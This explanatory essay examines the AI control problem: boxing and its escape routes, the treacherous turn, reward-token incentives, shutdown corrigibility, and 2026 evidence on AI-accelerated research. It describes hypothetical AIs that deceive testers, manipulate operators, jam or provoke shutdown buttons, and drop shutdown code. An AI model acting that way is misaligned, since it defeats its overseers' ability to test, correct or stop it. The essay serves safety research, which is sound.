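# Solving the control problem for superintelligence before its architecture is known

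## What is the control problem, and what would it mean to solve it in advance?

The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligent AI system does what its makers intend, or at least nothing catastrophic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, did much to make it widely known. Bostrom (2015) concluded his TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, by saying that people should work out a solution in advance, so that they have it by the time they need it. He said they may not be able to solve all of it beforehand, because engineers can perhaps put some elements in place only once they know the architecture, or design, of the system that will contain them, but that the more they solve in advance, the better the odds that the transition to machine intelligence goes well.

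Bostrom's call for an early solution is a recommendation, and his remark about architecture is a concession, which he hedges with a "might" and a "maybe". If nobody can solve the whole problem early, the recommendation depends largely on his claim about odds, because it loses much of its point unless a partial solution is worth something. He states that claim without a hedge and gives no argument for it in the talk.

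The worry is that somebody may work out how to build a superintelligence without solving the further problem of making it safe. In his talk, Bostrom ranks safety as the easier of the two problems. Yet *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile from the same year (Khatchadourian, 2015), reports Bostrom's worry that safety will take longer. Both can be true if safety work starts later, has fewer people on it, or consists of steps that nobody can hurry.

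### The terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A superintelligence need not have good intentions. Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at steering the world towards a goal, and that skill can serve almost any goal. In his simplified example, an AI whose goal is to make people smile does amusing things while it is weak. Once it is superintelligent, it can achieve that goal more effectively by putting electrodes in people's facial muscles.

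An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because AI systems improve AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, gave the idea its first formal expression, in a passage that Khatchadourian quotes: a machine that surpasses people at intellectual work could also design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Bostrom puts it as a ratio, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book on the subject, restates as follows:

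rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human researchers supply nearly all the effort. Past a crossover point, the system supplies most of it, and because its effort grows with its intelligence, growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Brundage collects doubts about this account from 2014 and 2015. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, with no single place to improve it. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more effort reliably produces faster progress, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought that growing complexity might stall AI research.

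Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Bostrom takes a fast or moderate takeoff seriously but doesn't rule out a slow one.

Architecture here means a system's algorithms, internal structure and training method. Solving the control problem "in advance" could mean solving it before superintelligence arrives, which is Bostrom's deadline, or before its architecture is known. Developers will know the architecture some time before superintelligence arrives, but nobody can say how long before. They may have years to study it if a familiar design grows until it passes human level, but very little time if a new design sets off a fast takeoff. Any safety work that needs the details of the architecture has to be done in that interval.

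### Two ways of controlling a superintelligence

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, approaches the control problem through the principal-agent problem, which economists have long studied. It arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act for it. A summary of Bostrom's chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent looked at or how hard he bargained, and the agent will not have to live in the house.

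In an AI project, the sponsor has to trust the developers, and the developers have to trust the system they build. The sponsor can use the usual remedies, such as background checks, version control for the software, and independent auditors. Bostrom reserves the name "control problem" for the relationship between the developers and the system. He thinks it calls for new techniques, because a system that can plan may behave well in trials for strategic reasons, which makes trials an unreliable way to learn whether to trust it. The developers face this problem before a superintelligence exists. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blog commentary on the chapter, notes that they actually create its precursor.

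Bostrom divides the possible techniques into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do.

The simplest form of capability control is a box. The developers keep the system on isolated hardware, with no robotic arms or network connection, and let it communicate only through a narrow channel, in the extreme case by answering yes or no. Bostrom argues that a box is easy to build, combines with most other methods, and is unlikely to cause a disaster that would not have happened anyway. It also suits many architectures, including ones whose designers never thought about safety.

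Bostrom doubts that confinement would hold forever. A system without any manipulators might still produce radio signals by shuffling the electrons in its own circuits. A metal mesh would block those signals, but he wonders how many other holes nobody has thought of. A superintelligence could also persuade or trick the people who read its answers, and if nobody reads them, the system is useless. Even someone who only inspects the hardware may see what the system has arranged for him to see. In his talk, Bostrom makes the same point by noting that human hackers find bugs all the time and get past disconnected networks by talking employees into handing over their account details. He concludes that the system will get out sooner or later, so it has to be safe when it does.

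Some readers thought this too gloomy. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, records two of them. The science writer Brian Clegg asked why people could not pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked, as they would any other faulty product. Bostrom replies that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had every reason to switch humanity off but failed, because humans foresee threats and plan around them. The disagreement depends on whether the operators would notice the trouble while the system still runs on machines they control. Clegg and Kelly assume that they would. That is a fair assumption for weaker systems, but a large one for a system that tries to go unnoticed and plans better than its operators.

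Another objection, from the reading group's notes, applies even to a box that works. Confining one system does nothing about the next project, whose developers may be less careful, so boxes and similar limits "seem to just stall" a superintelligence. According to the same notes, this may be too pessimistic, since a confined AI could do useful work or help the world reach a more stable position. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) goes further in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, presenting motivation selection as the only method with a chance of avoiding catastrophe. That fairly represents Bostrom's conclusion but understates the value he sees in capability control, since he calls physical confinement "icing on the cake" and holds that independent safeguards improve the odds. Even a method that only stalls a superintelligence gives more time to anyone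 waiting to study its architecture.

Bostrom thinks the obvious form of motivation selection, writing down the right goal, is close to hopeless for the reason the smiling example shows. He takes one alternative, indirect normativity, more seriously. The designers specify a procedure for finding out what the AI should value, and build the AI to want to follow whatever the procedure yields. For example, its goal might be to achieve what people would have wished it to achieve had they thought long and hard. This approach is attractive because the superintelligence does most of the difficult thinking. In the talk, Bostrom also hopes for an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what people value, and he is "fairly optimistic" that somebody can make this work.

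Engineers can put a box around almost any machine without understanding it, but to give it an aim they have to change its internals, and how they do that depends on how it works. So giving a machine an aim, which is the kind of control Bostrom trusts in the long run, is more likely to require knowing the architecture, at least in part, though people can debate what the procedure should be long before they know what sort of system will carry it out.

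### The sparrows

Bostrom opens the book with a fable about a flock of sparrows who decide that an owl would make their lives easier. Pastus, an elder, proposes looking for an owlet or an egg, though a crow chick or a baby weasel might also do. A sparrow named Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds very hard and finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off to search, while two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They soon find it as hard as Pastus said, especially without an owl to practise on, but they carry on, afraid that the others will return before they have an answer. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

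Scronkfinkle asks whether the sparrows should learn to tame an owl before bringing one home, which parallels the TED talk's recommendation to work on the control problem in advance. The sparrows who stay behind have no owl to practice on, just as the talk concedes that parts of the control problem may have to wait until the architecture is known. They can't even be sure they are preparing for an owl, since the others might bring back a crow chick or a weasel. The fable leaves open whether anything they work out beforehand will be useful when the egg arrives. Bostrom's claim that solving more of the problem in advance improves the odds requires that some of it will be.

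### Four meanings of "solved"

Whether the sparrows can succeed depends on what counts as success. "Solving the control problem" may mean stating it clearly, finding a method that works in theory, implementing a method in a given system, or gathering evidence that the implementation worked. One small part of the problem, making an AI accept shutdown by its operators, is enough to show the differences.

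The requirement that an AI stop when its operators tell it to is hard to state precisely. It leaves open whether an AI complies if it hides the shutdown button, talks the operator out of pressing it, stops but leaves a copy running elsewhere, or provokes the operators into pressing it because it would rather not work. A clear statement of the problem settles such cases. Shutdown illustrates Bertrand Russell's remark, which Bostrom recalls, that people do not realise how vague everything is until they try to make it precise.

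A method is a design together with an argument that any system built to it will satisfy the statement. In an example adapted from one of Bostrom's incentive schemes, the designers give the AI a single final aim, which is to receive secret number sequences that Bostrom calls cryptographic reward tokens. They also cap the total value on offer, so that the next token always carries 99% of the remaining value. The operators hand out tokens while the AI cooperates and destroy them if it tries to seize them. Bostrom calculates that an AI that maximises value will always cooperate if defecting always brings at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating brings a risk of less than 1%.

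Shutdown is a harder case than ordinary cooperation, because an AI that stops gives up all later tokens as well. Let the operators pay one last token for stopping. Compliance is then worth slightly more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the remaining value. Resistance at a 2% risk is worth at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802, if it wins the AI every later token. Bostrom's margin no longer guarantees the result. If resistance carries a 5% risk instead, its value falls to 0.9505 at most and the AI complies. The reasoning holds for any system that maximises value and wants only tokens, whatever its code looks like, and in that sense it is architecture-independent. (Formal work on shutdown goes well beyond this sum.)

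Implementing the method requires building a real system whose only goal is to obtain tokens. If people wrote the program by hand, they could perhaps specify that goal directly. But Bostrom had already observed in the talk that AI had moved from handcrafted knowledge to algorithms that learn from data. The developers of a learning system have to find a training procedure that produces the goal, and they cannot do that for a design they have never seen. They also have to convince the AI that it has better odds of getting tokens by cooperating than by taking over the reward mechanism. Bostrom concedes that the AI may doubt that the operators will deliver the tokens, or judge that it can take over the mechanism at little risk.

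Operators also need evidence that their control method works. If they press the button in a test and the AI stops, they still cannot tell what it wants. An AI that wants only tokens would stop, but so would one that wants something else and expects good behaviour to earn its release. Better evidence might come from the system's internal states, or from a trial that the AI cannot distinguish from real use. Bostrom also suggests that an elegant, mathematically specified architecture might let people formally verify important parts of its behaviour. The system's design determines which of these options are available.

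A project can have some of the four without the others. Developers might train a system that stops every time they ask, without a theory of why it does. Or they might have a proof about an ideal system but not know how to build a system that the proof applies to. Bostrom's wording distinguishes some of the four. In the talk, the elements that may have to wait are ones that engineers "put in place", which is implementation. In the book, he writes that people must solve the problem in advance and also implement the solution successfully in the first system to attain superintelligence. He doesn't mention evidence in either sentence, although the developers would need it to decide whether to let that system run.

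## Why would it have to be solved before superintelligence exists?

Engineers have made most technologies safer by using them, watching what failed and repairing it. The case for solving the control problem in advance is a case for thinking that this method will not work on a superintelligence, or will not work in time. Bostrom never sets it out as a list, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Building a superintelligence and making it safe are separate problems, so somebody may solve the first without the second.
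2. If a superintelligence turns out to be unsafe, people may have no way to correct it or undo the damage.
3. Good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one.
4. Safety research takes time, and extra people and money cannot compress all of it.
5. The passage from systems that people can correct to systems that they cannot may be too short for repairs.

If all five hold, the makers need a solution before any system exists that could stop them from correcting it. This threshold may come before full superintelligence, because a system could be good enough at hacking and persuasion to keep itself running while people were still better than it at many other things.

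### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The argument builds on I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The condition is odd, because a machine docile enough to give honest instructions for its own control would hardly need them. Bostrom repeats the line about the last invention in his TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, but leaves out the condition.

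Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the intelligence explosion a problem for safety research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits him with popularising, and perhaps coining, the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. A chain reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, fewer than one further fission. Once the average passes one, even slightly, the reaction grows by itself, but someone who had watched the reactor only below that point would have seen nothing alarming.

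Yudkowsky concluded that the mere possibility of such a jump sets a higher standard for safety methods. They cannot depend on the programmers being able to monitor or rewrite the AI against its will, or to keep control of a reward button, because a much smarter system could take those abilities away.

Bostrom's 2014 book gave the argument its fullest philosophical treatment and added the idea of a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They put less weight on an intelligence explosion than on the existence of a threshold, however fast AI approaches it.

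### Can somebody solve the first problem alone?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal. On this view, a team that built a superintelligence could not rely on its intelligence to make it safe. Brundage illustrates the thesis with an agent as clever as Einstein whose only goal is to count blades of grass. Nobody would expect to meet a person like that, but the description contains no contradiction, and an artificial mind would not have human motives by default.

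A better objection is that developers have to solve some of the safety problem to have a product, because customers will not pay for a system that ignores instructions. This commercial pressure is real and applies to any failure that customers notice, but it gives developers much less reason to look for failures that no customer has encountered because they would appear only past the threshold of superintelligence.

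How developers divide their computing power offers a rough check on the first premise. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the portion used for research by AI systems. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally, so the real share may be higher. Safety research may also need less computing power. Still, a company can evidently put far more computing power into one kind of work than the other, which is all that the premise requires.

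### Why might a failure be permanent?

Betz reconstructs Bostrom's answer from three claims: a superintelligence would have the means to take control of the Earth's resources, its goals could be almost anything, and whatever its goals were, it would probably pursue the same intermediate ones, above all acquiring resources. Bostrom calls the last claim the instrumental convergence thesis, and Brundage lists other intermediate goals it covers, including self-preservation and keeping one's present goals intact. A capable planner with nearly any goal has a reason to resist correction, because it can't achieve that goal if people switch it off and will stop pursuing it if they rewrite its goals.

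Bostrom adds in the talk that people may come to depend on a system too heavily to switch it off, and asks where the off switch to the internet is. Such dependence can develop even if the system has no hostile plan.

Robin Hanson rejects the first of the three claims. He thinks there is no single place to improve intelligence, and he sees no plausible way for one project to increase its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world. A system that went wrong would then face many others of similar strength, which people could use to contain it. This weakens the case that a single AI would take over, but the other systems would help only if they were safe themselves, and developers who copy one another's methods may copy the same flaw. The premise is also only that a failure *may* be permanent, and someone who gives that a one-in-ten chance still has a strong reason not to rely on repairs.

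### The treacherous turn

Suppose an AI understands its situation and has aims that its makers did not intend. While it is weak, they would retrain it or shut it down if it openly misbehaved, so it does better by cooperating. As it grows more capable, it gets better at judging what they want to see, and its record improves. The makers conclude that smarter systems are safer. When the AI is strong enough that they can no longer stop it, it stops cooperating, without warning or provocation. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

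The difficulty is one of evidence, and a small invented calculation brings it out. Say that the makers start with even odds that their system has the right aims. A system with the right aims always passes their test. A system with the wrong aims passes with probability *q*, which depends on how well it can hide them. After a pass, the probability that the aims are right is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *q*)

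If a clumsy system with *q* = 0.1 passes the test, its makers' confidence rises from 50% to 91%. If a skilful one with *q* = 0.9 passes, their confidence rises only to 53%, and at *q* = 1 it doesn't change. More tests of the same sort add little, because a system that sees through one will probably see through the next. Since *q* tends to rise with capability, behavioural tests become less informative as the stakes increase.

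The turn can happen without deceit. Bostrom's smile-making AI has the same aim all along and changes only its methods, so a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong. This is why Bostrom says an AI's values must match ours in every novel context, as well as in the familiar ones where people can easily check its behavior.

AI systems that deceive clumsily would probably appear before ones that deceive well, and developers would probably catch some of them. That would be a valuable warning if developers treated it as one. They might instead train the system until the visible misbehaviour stopped. This could remove the bad aim or only teach the system to hide it better, and the two look the same from the outside.

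### The dispute over the first critical try

In June 2022, Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough that a mistake would kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

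Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. He accepts that people must get the first critical try right, but he denies that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear, set standards for understanding a system's internals, and find out which methods work, as they do in other sciences. But nothing forces them to finish this work. A badly designed bridge falls down, whereas an AI with a hidden flaw may keep selling well. Christiano therefore expects the missing feedback to make the institutional problem much harder but the scientific one only somewhat harder.

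Yudkowsky and Soares divide an AI project into a period before, when the AI is too weak to resist its makers, and a period after, when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second. They compare this to a space probe. Its builders test it at length on the ground, yet probes still fail in space because conditions there differ in some way nobody allowed for, and nobody can reach the probe to fix it. Yudkowsky also argued, in his earlier list, that some alignment problems will not arise in systems too weak to be dangerous.

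The two sides disagree about how much the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. If each generation is only a little more capable than the one before, Christiano can argue that testing the last safe system comes very close to testing the first dangerous one. But at the threshold, a small gain in ability is enough for an AI's resistance to succeed where it would have failed before, even if its aims haven't changed. Researchers can try to test how an AI would behave past that threshold by staging a fake chance to escape, though the result means little if the AI realizes the chance is fake.

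Christiano seems right about the science, so solving the control problem "in advance" can include building and breaking any number of weaker systems, rather than relying on theory alone. Yudkowsky and Soares need a narrower claim, that the last step happens without a rehearsal. Christiano grants most of that claim when he accepts that there is a first critical try.

### A ten-year example

Some safety research must be done in sequence, so adding staff cannot finish it sooner. AI systems may speed up part of the work, but people who want to check the result still have to read it. The Decoder reported that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that AI writes so much of it. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

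AI might also help safety research less than it helps capabilities research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to verify, such as making a program run faster. It is hard to verify that a system has the right aims. If so, AI would speed up the arrival of superintelligence more than it would speed up the safety work.

Suppose making a superintelligence safe takes ten years of work, and researchers can do seven of them before they know the architecture but the other three only afterward. Suppose also that developers settle on the architecture one year before the threshold and can pause for one year, which gives researchers two years to finish. They will fall one year short if they have already done the first seven years of work, and eight years short if they have done none.

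Early work fails to save the project here, but without it the project has no chance. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Shortfall with early work | Shortfall without early work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 8 years |
| The pause lasts two years | None | 7 years |
| Late research goes twice as fast | None | 3 years |
| Developers know the architecture four years ahead | None | 5 years |

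Any one of these changes would let the prepared project finish in time, but none would bring the unprepared project close to doing so. To finish in two years, the prepared researchers would have to work one and a half times as fast as planned, and the unprepared researchers five times as fast.

The example assumes that seven of the ten years' work can be done before the architecture is known, which a sceptic would dispute. If researchers could do only one year's work beforehand, the shortfall would be seven years with an early start and eight without one, so starting early would hardly matter. The example also assumes that somebody will do the early work. Betz finds an argument in Bostrom's book that this may not happen by itself, because society will prepare seriously only when a large effort to build superintelligence is under way. On that reasoning, an early start on *building* could be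 good for safety, because the builders would begin with more primitive technology and take longer, which would give everyone else more time to prepare.

### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

The time between knowing the architecture and reaching superintelligence depends on how fast AI improves near the end. In the talk, Bostrom expects AI to pass human level without stopping. He points out that neurons fire perhaps 200 times a second while transistors switch billions of times, that signals in a computer can travel at the speed of light, and that a computer can be as big as a warehouse. These facts show that AI could far surpass human intelligence, but not how quickly it would do so.

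Cunningham and colleagues approach the question as economists. They ask whether AI progress could go on accelerating if people stopped adding researchers and computing power. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems contribute more research, and more research yields better algorithms. Meanwhile the easy discoveries run out. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

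Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The critical threshold for their product is one, as in Yudkowsky's reactor.

For the first term, they compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the term is about 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score, and get about 6.5. Nobody has measured the second, but they calculate that it would have to be about 0.15 (1 ÷ 6.5), which means every extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

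To see how close the companies are to self-sustaining feedback, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high. So the feedback does not yet look strong enough to sustain itself, although they believe it is getting stronger.

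The margin depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that figure replaces threefold and everything else stays the same, the required gain falls to about 7% a point, which is less than the 9%. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster, each unit of effort may be producing less progress. The calculation is useful for identifying what needs to be measured, but it is a weak basis for judging the present situation.

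An acceleration could also stall. AI might improve one part of the training process until another part, which it cannot improve, limits progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double in efficiency. Researchers may run short of data, or of computing power for experiments. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, say the evidence for these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get growth without limit within six years from a simple simulation, but only by assuming that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

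AI does not yet do all of AI research anywhere. Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic makes these ratings itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. The index also does not measure how fast the research goes. Claude could do a quarter of the tasks without the next model arriving any sooner if the hardest remaining tasks still set the pace.

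From August to October 2026, METR tried to measure the pace directly by examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people, and very little to extra computing power.

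That is the best outside evidence so far, but it has serious weaknesses. The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the real improvement, and the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. He may be right, but without that evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement.

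A near-doubling of speed does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration on its own can still speed up progress considerably while companies keep adding staff and chips. If an intelligence explosion is any rapid rise caused by AI improving AI, its early stage may be under way at Anthropic. Nobody has shown that the rise would continue on its own, which is the part that Good called unquestionable.

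Full automation of AI research would not be a good signal to wait for either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooks the possibility of a large acceleration before that point.

### If the takeoff is slow

Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the fastest economic change in history. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At the present growth rate of about 3% a year, a doubling takes more than twenty years.

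A slow takeoff removes, or at least weakens, the fifth premise, because people would have years to study systems close to the final design. The fourth premise also loses some of its force, since being unable to hurry the work matters less when there is time for it. In the last row of the table, which is an example of a slow takeoff, researchers have four years' notice. The prepared ones finish with two years to spare, counting the pause, and the unprepared ones still fail.

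The two problems are separate whether superintelligence is developed quickly or slowly. A company can neglect safety for ten years as easily as for one, and a long, profitable period of development before superintelligence may encourage it to.

Slower development would only partly reduce the risk of a treacherous turn. The makers would see more generations of systems before one could resist them and win, so they would have more chances to catch a clumsy deceiver and to check whether their methods carry over from one generation to the next. But some system must still be the first with that ability, and its good behavior until then could reflect either good goals or deception.

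The argument depends most on the premise that a failure would be permanent, since people who could always repair a failure would not need a solution beforehand. In a slow takeoff, as Hanson argued, a single system is less likely to get far ahead of all the others, so one bad failure is less likely to be permanent. But people would also have more time to hand over work to systems that they could not later do without. A slow takeoff lets researchers do more of the work after the architecture is known, but they still have to finish before a failure could become permanent.

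## Which parts can be worked out without knowing the architecture?

In the ten-year example, researchers could do seven years' work before anyone knew the architecture. That assumes they can learn something about a system before anyone has designed it. Mathematicians routinely prove things about every object that fits a description. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, holds for every right-angled triangle, including ones nobody has drawn. Similarly, a researcher can describe an agent as anything that picks the action with the highest expected value on some measure, then prove results that hold for every such agent, whether it runs on handwritten rules, a neural network or a design not yet invented.

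The result holds only for systems that fit the description, and nobody can check whether a system fits before it exists. Real systems will also fit it only roughly. A carpenter can use Pythagoras's theorem on a corner that is slightly off square, because a small error in the angle makes only a small error in the diagonal. Similarly, a theorem about agents is useful to an engineer only if small departures from its assumptions make only small errors in its conclusion, which is not true of every theorem.

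Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use chess as an analogy in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that traces every possible move and reply to the end of the game, then works backwards to the best move. No computer can search that far, but Shannon's description defined exactly what programmers' shortcuts were supposed to approximate.

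Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted an account of intelligent agents similar to Shannon's account of chess. They argue that to trust a system, people need to know precisely what problem it should solve and why this particular system solves it. Nobody can explain why a system works until it exists, but people can already study the problem. The comparison with chess makes the project look somewhat easier than it is, because Shannon had the complete rules of the game and nobody has complete rules for the world in which a superintelligence would act.

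### Choices that any design involves

Bostrom's 2014 book lists four choices that somebody has to make for any superintelligence, on purpose or by default. Goal content is what the AI should pursue, and how it should interpret the description of its goal. Decision theory is the rule it uses to choose an action, given its beliefs and goals. Epistemology includes what it assumes before it has any evidence. If an AI initially gives a possibility a probability of exactly zero, no evidence will change its mind. Ratification is whether and how people should review the AI's plans before it carries them out.

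People can debate all four without writing any code, and philosophers had been debating some of them for decades. Bostrom also thinks the answers need not be perfect, since a system designed well enough to recognise its own flaws could correct them. But listing the choices doesn't show how to implement them. An engineer may have nowhere to enter a decision theory in a system that learns from data, even though the finished system will have some way of making decisions.

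Soares and Fallenstein turned questions like these into technical problems. They chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few others were studying, that concerned safety in particular, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. Corrigibility meets the last criterion because an AI with a reason to deceive its makers can't be trusted to work out how to remove that reason. They left out program verification, which they consider crucial, because many people were already working on it.

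One problem Soares and Fallenstein describe concerns two identical machines playing the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A machine using standard causal reasoning would betray. But two copies of one program will make the same choice, so a machine that cooperates can count on the other to cooperate too. To see this, the machine has to reason correctly about what would follow from a choice it won't make, and Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory theory of how to do that.

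Another problem arises when a machine designs a smarter one. The designer can't predict everything its successor will do, or the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, perhaps that both reason in the same way and that this way of reasoning is sound. But work by the logician Kurt Gödel and others implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system that proves its own soundness is inconsistent.

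Soares and Fallenstein concede that without working designs it is "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the work of aligning real systems. They also accept that early research may prove irrelevant. They favor doing it anyway because ordinary AI research might never supply the missing theory. Developers might be able to build a superintelligence without that theory, using a crude way of reasoning that is too unreliable for building a safe one.

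### The shutdown problem

Bostrom's reward tokens made an AI accept shutdown only if the operators got the payments right. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, found that the same difficulty affects any agent that maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Their agent acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. They look for a utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome, that meets five conditions:

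1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make them press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious but flawed approach is to give the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its normal task and thinks there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. It can jam the button or provoke them into pressing it, and either action would reduce its utility by 1.

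| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Jam the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent jams the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent gets itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. When manipulation lowers the agent's payoff by 1, the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 8 and 12. If manipulation lowers the payoff by only 0.1, that range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. The right reward can also change. An agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown, so the earlier reward may now be too low.

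Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, proposed a correction that moves with the agent's expectations, which he called utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent whose programmers press the button receives

utility of shutting down + expected normal utility without a press − expected utility of shutting down after a press

The added term compensates the agent for the work it will miss if it is shut down, and the subtracted term removes anything it expected to gain from shutdown. Its expected utility is therefore the same whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down on command and won't give up any expected utility to change the chance that the button is pressed.

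The agent won't give up any utility to preserve the shutdown mechanism either. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that including code to stop the machines when somebody presses the button would lower the agent's utility by 0.01, and that omitting the code would make a shutdown worse by 1,000. The correction cancels the 1,000, so the agent counts only the 0.01 and omits the code. In a talk at Google that MIRI also published, Soares said that such a system would readily approve an update that deletes every reference to the button as dead code.

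The correction also gives the agent a reason to have its shutdown button pressed when things go badly. Suppose the agent's normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected normal utility without a press would be 10. The correction gives the agent the same utility after a press, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might threaten to do damage whenever things go badly, so that its programmers press the button for it.

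Soares and colleagues leave the problem open. They suspect that no simple combination of a normal goal and a shutdown goal will work, because an agent that acts exactly as its normal goal dictates until someone presses the shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working beforehand. This argument doesn't depend on how the agent is built. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later explanation of their paper, stresses that the paper's results follow directly from expected utility maximisation, without unusual assumptions about agents.

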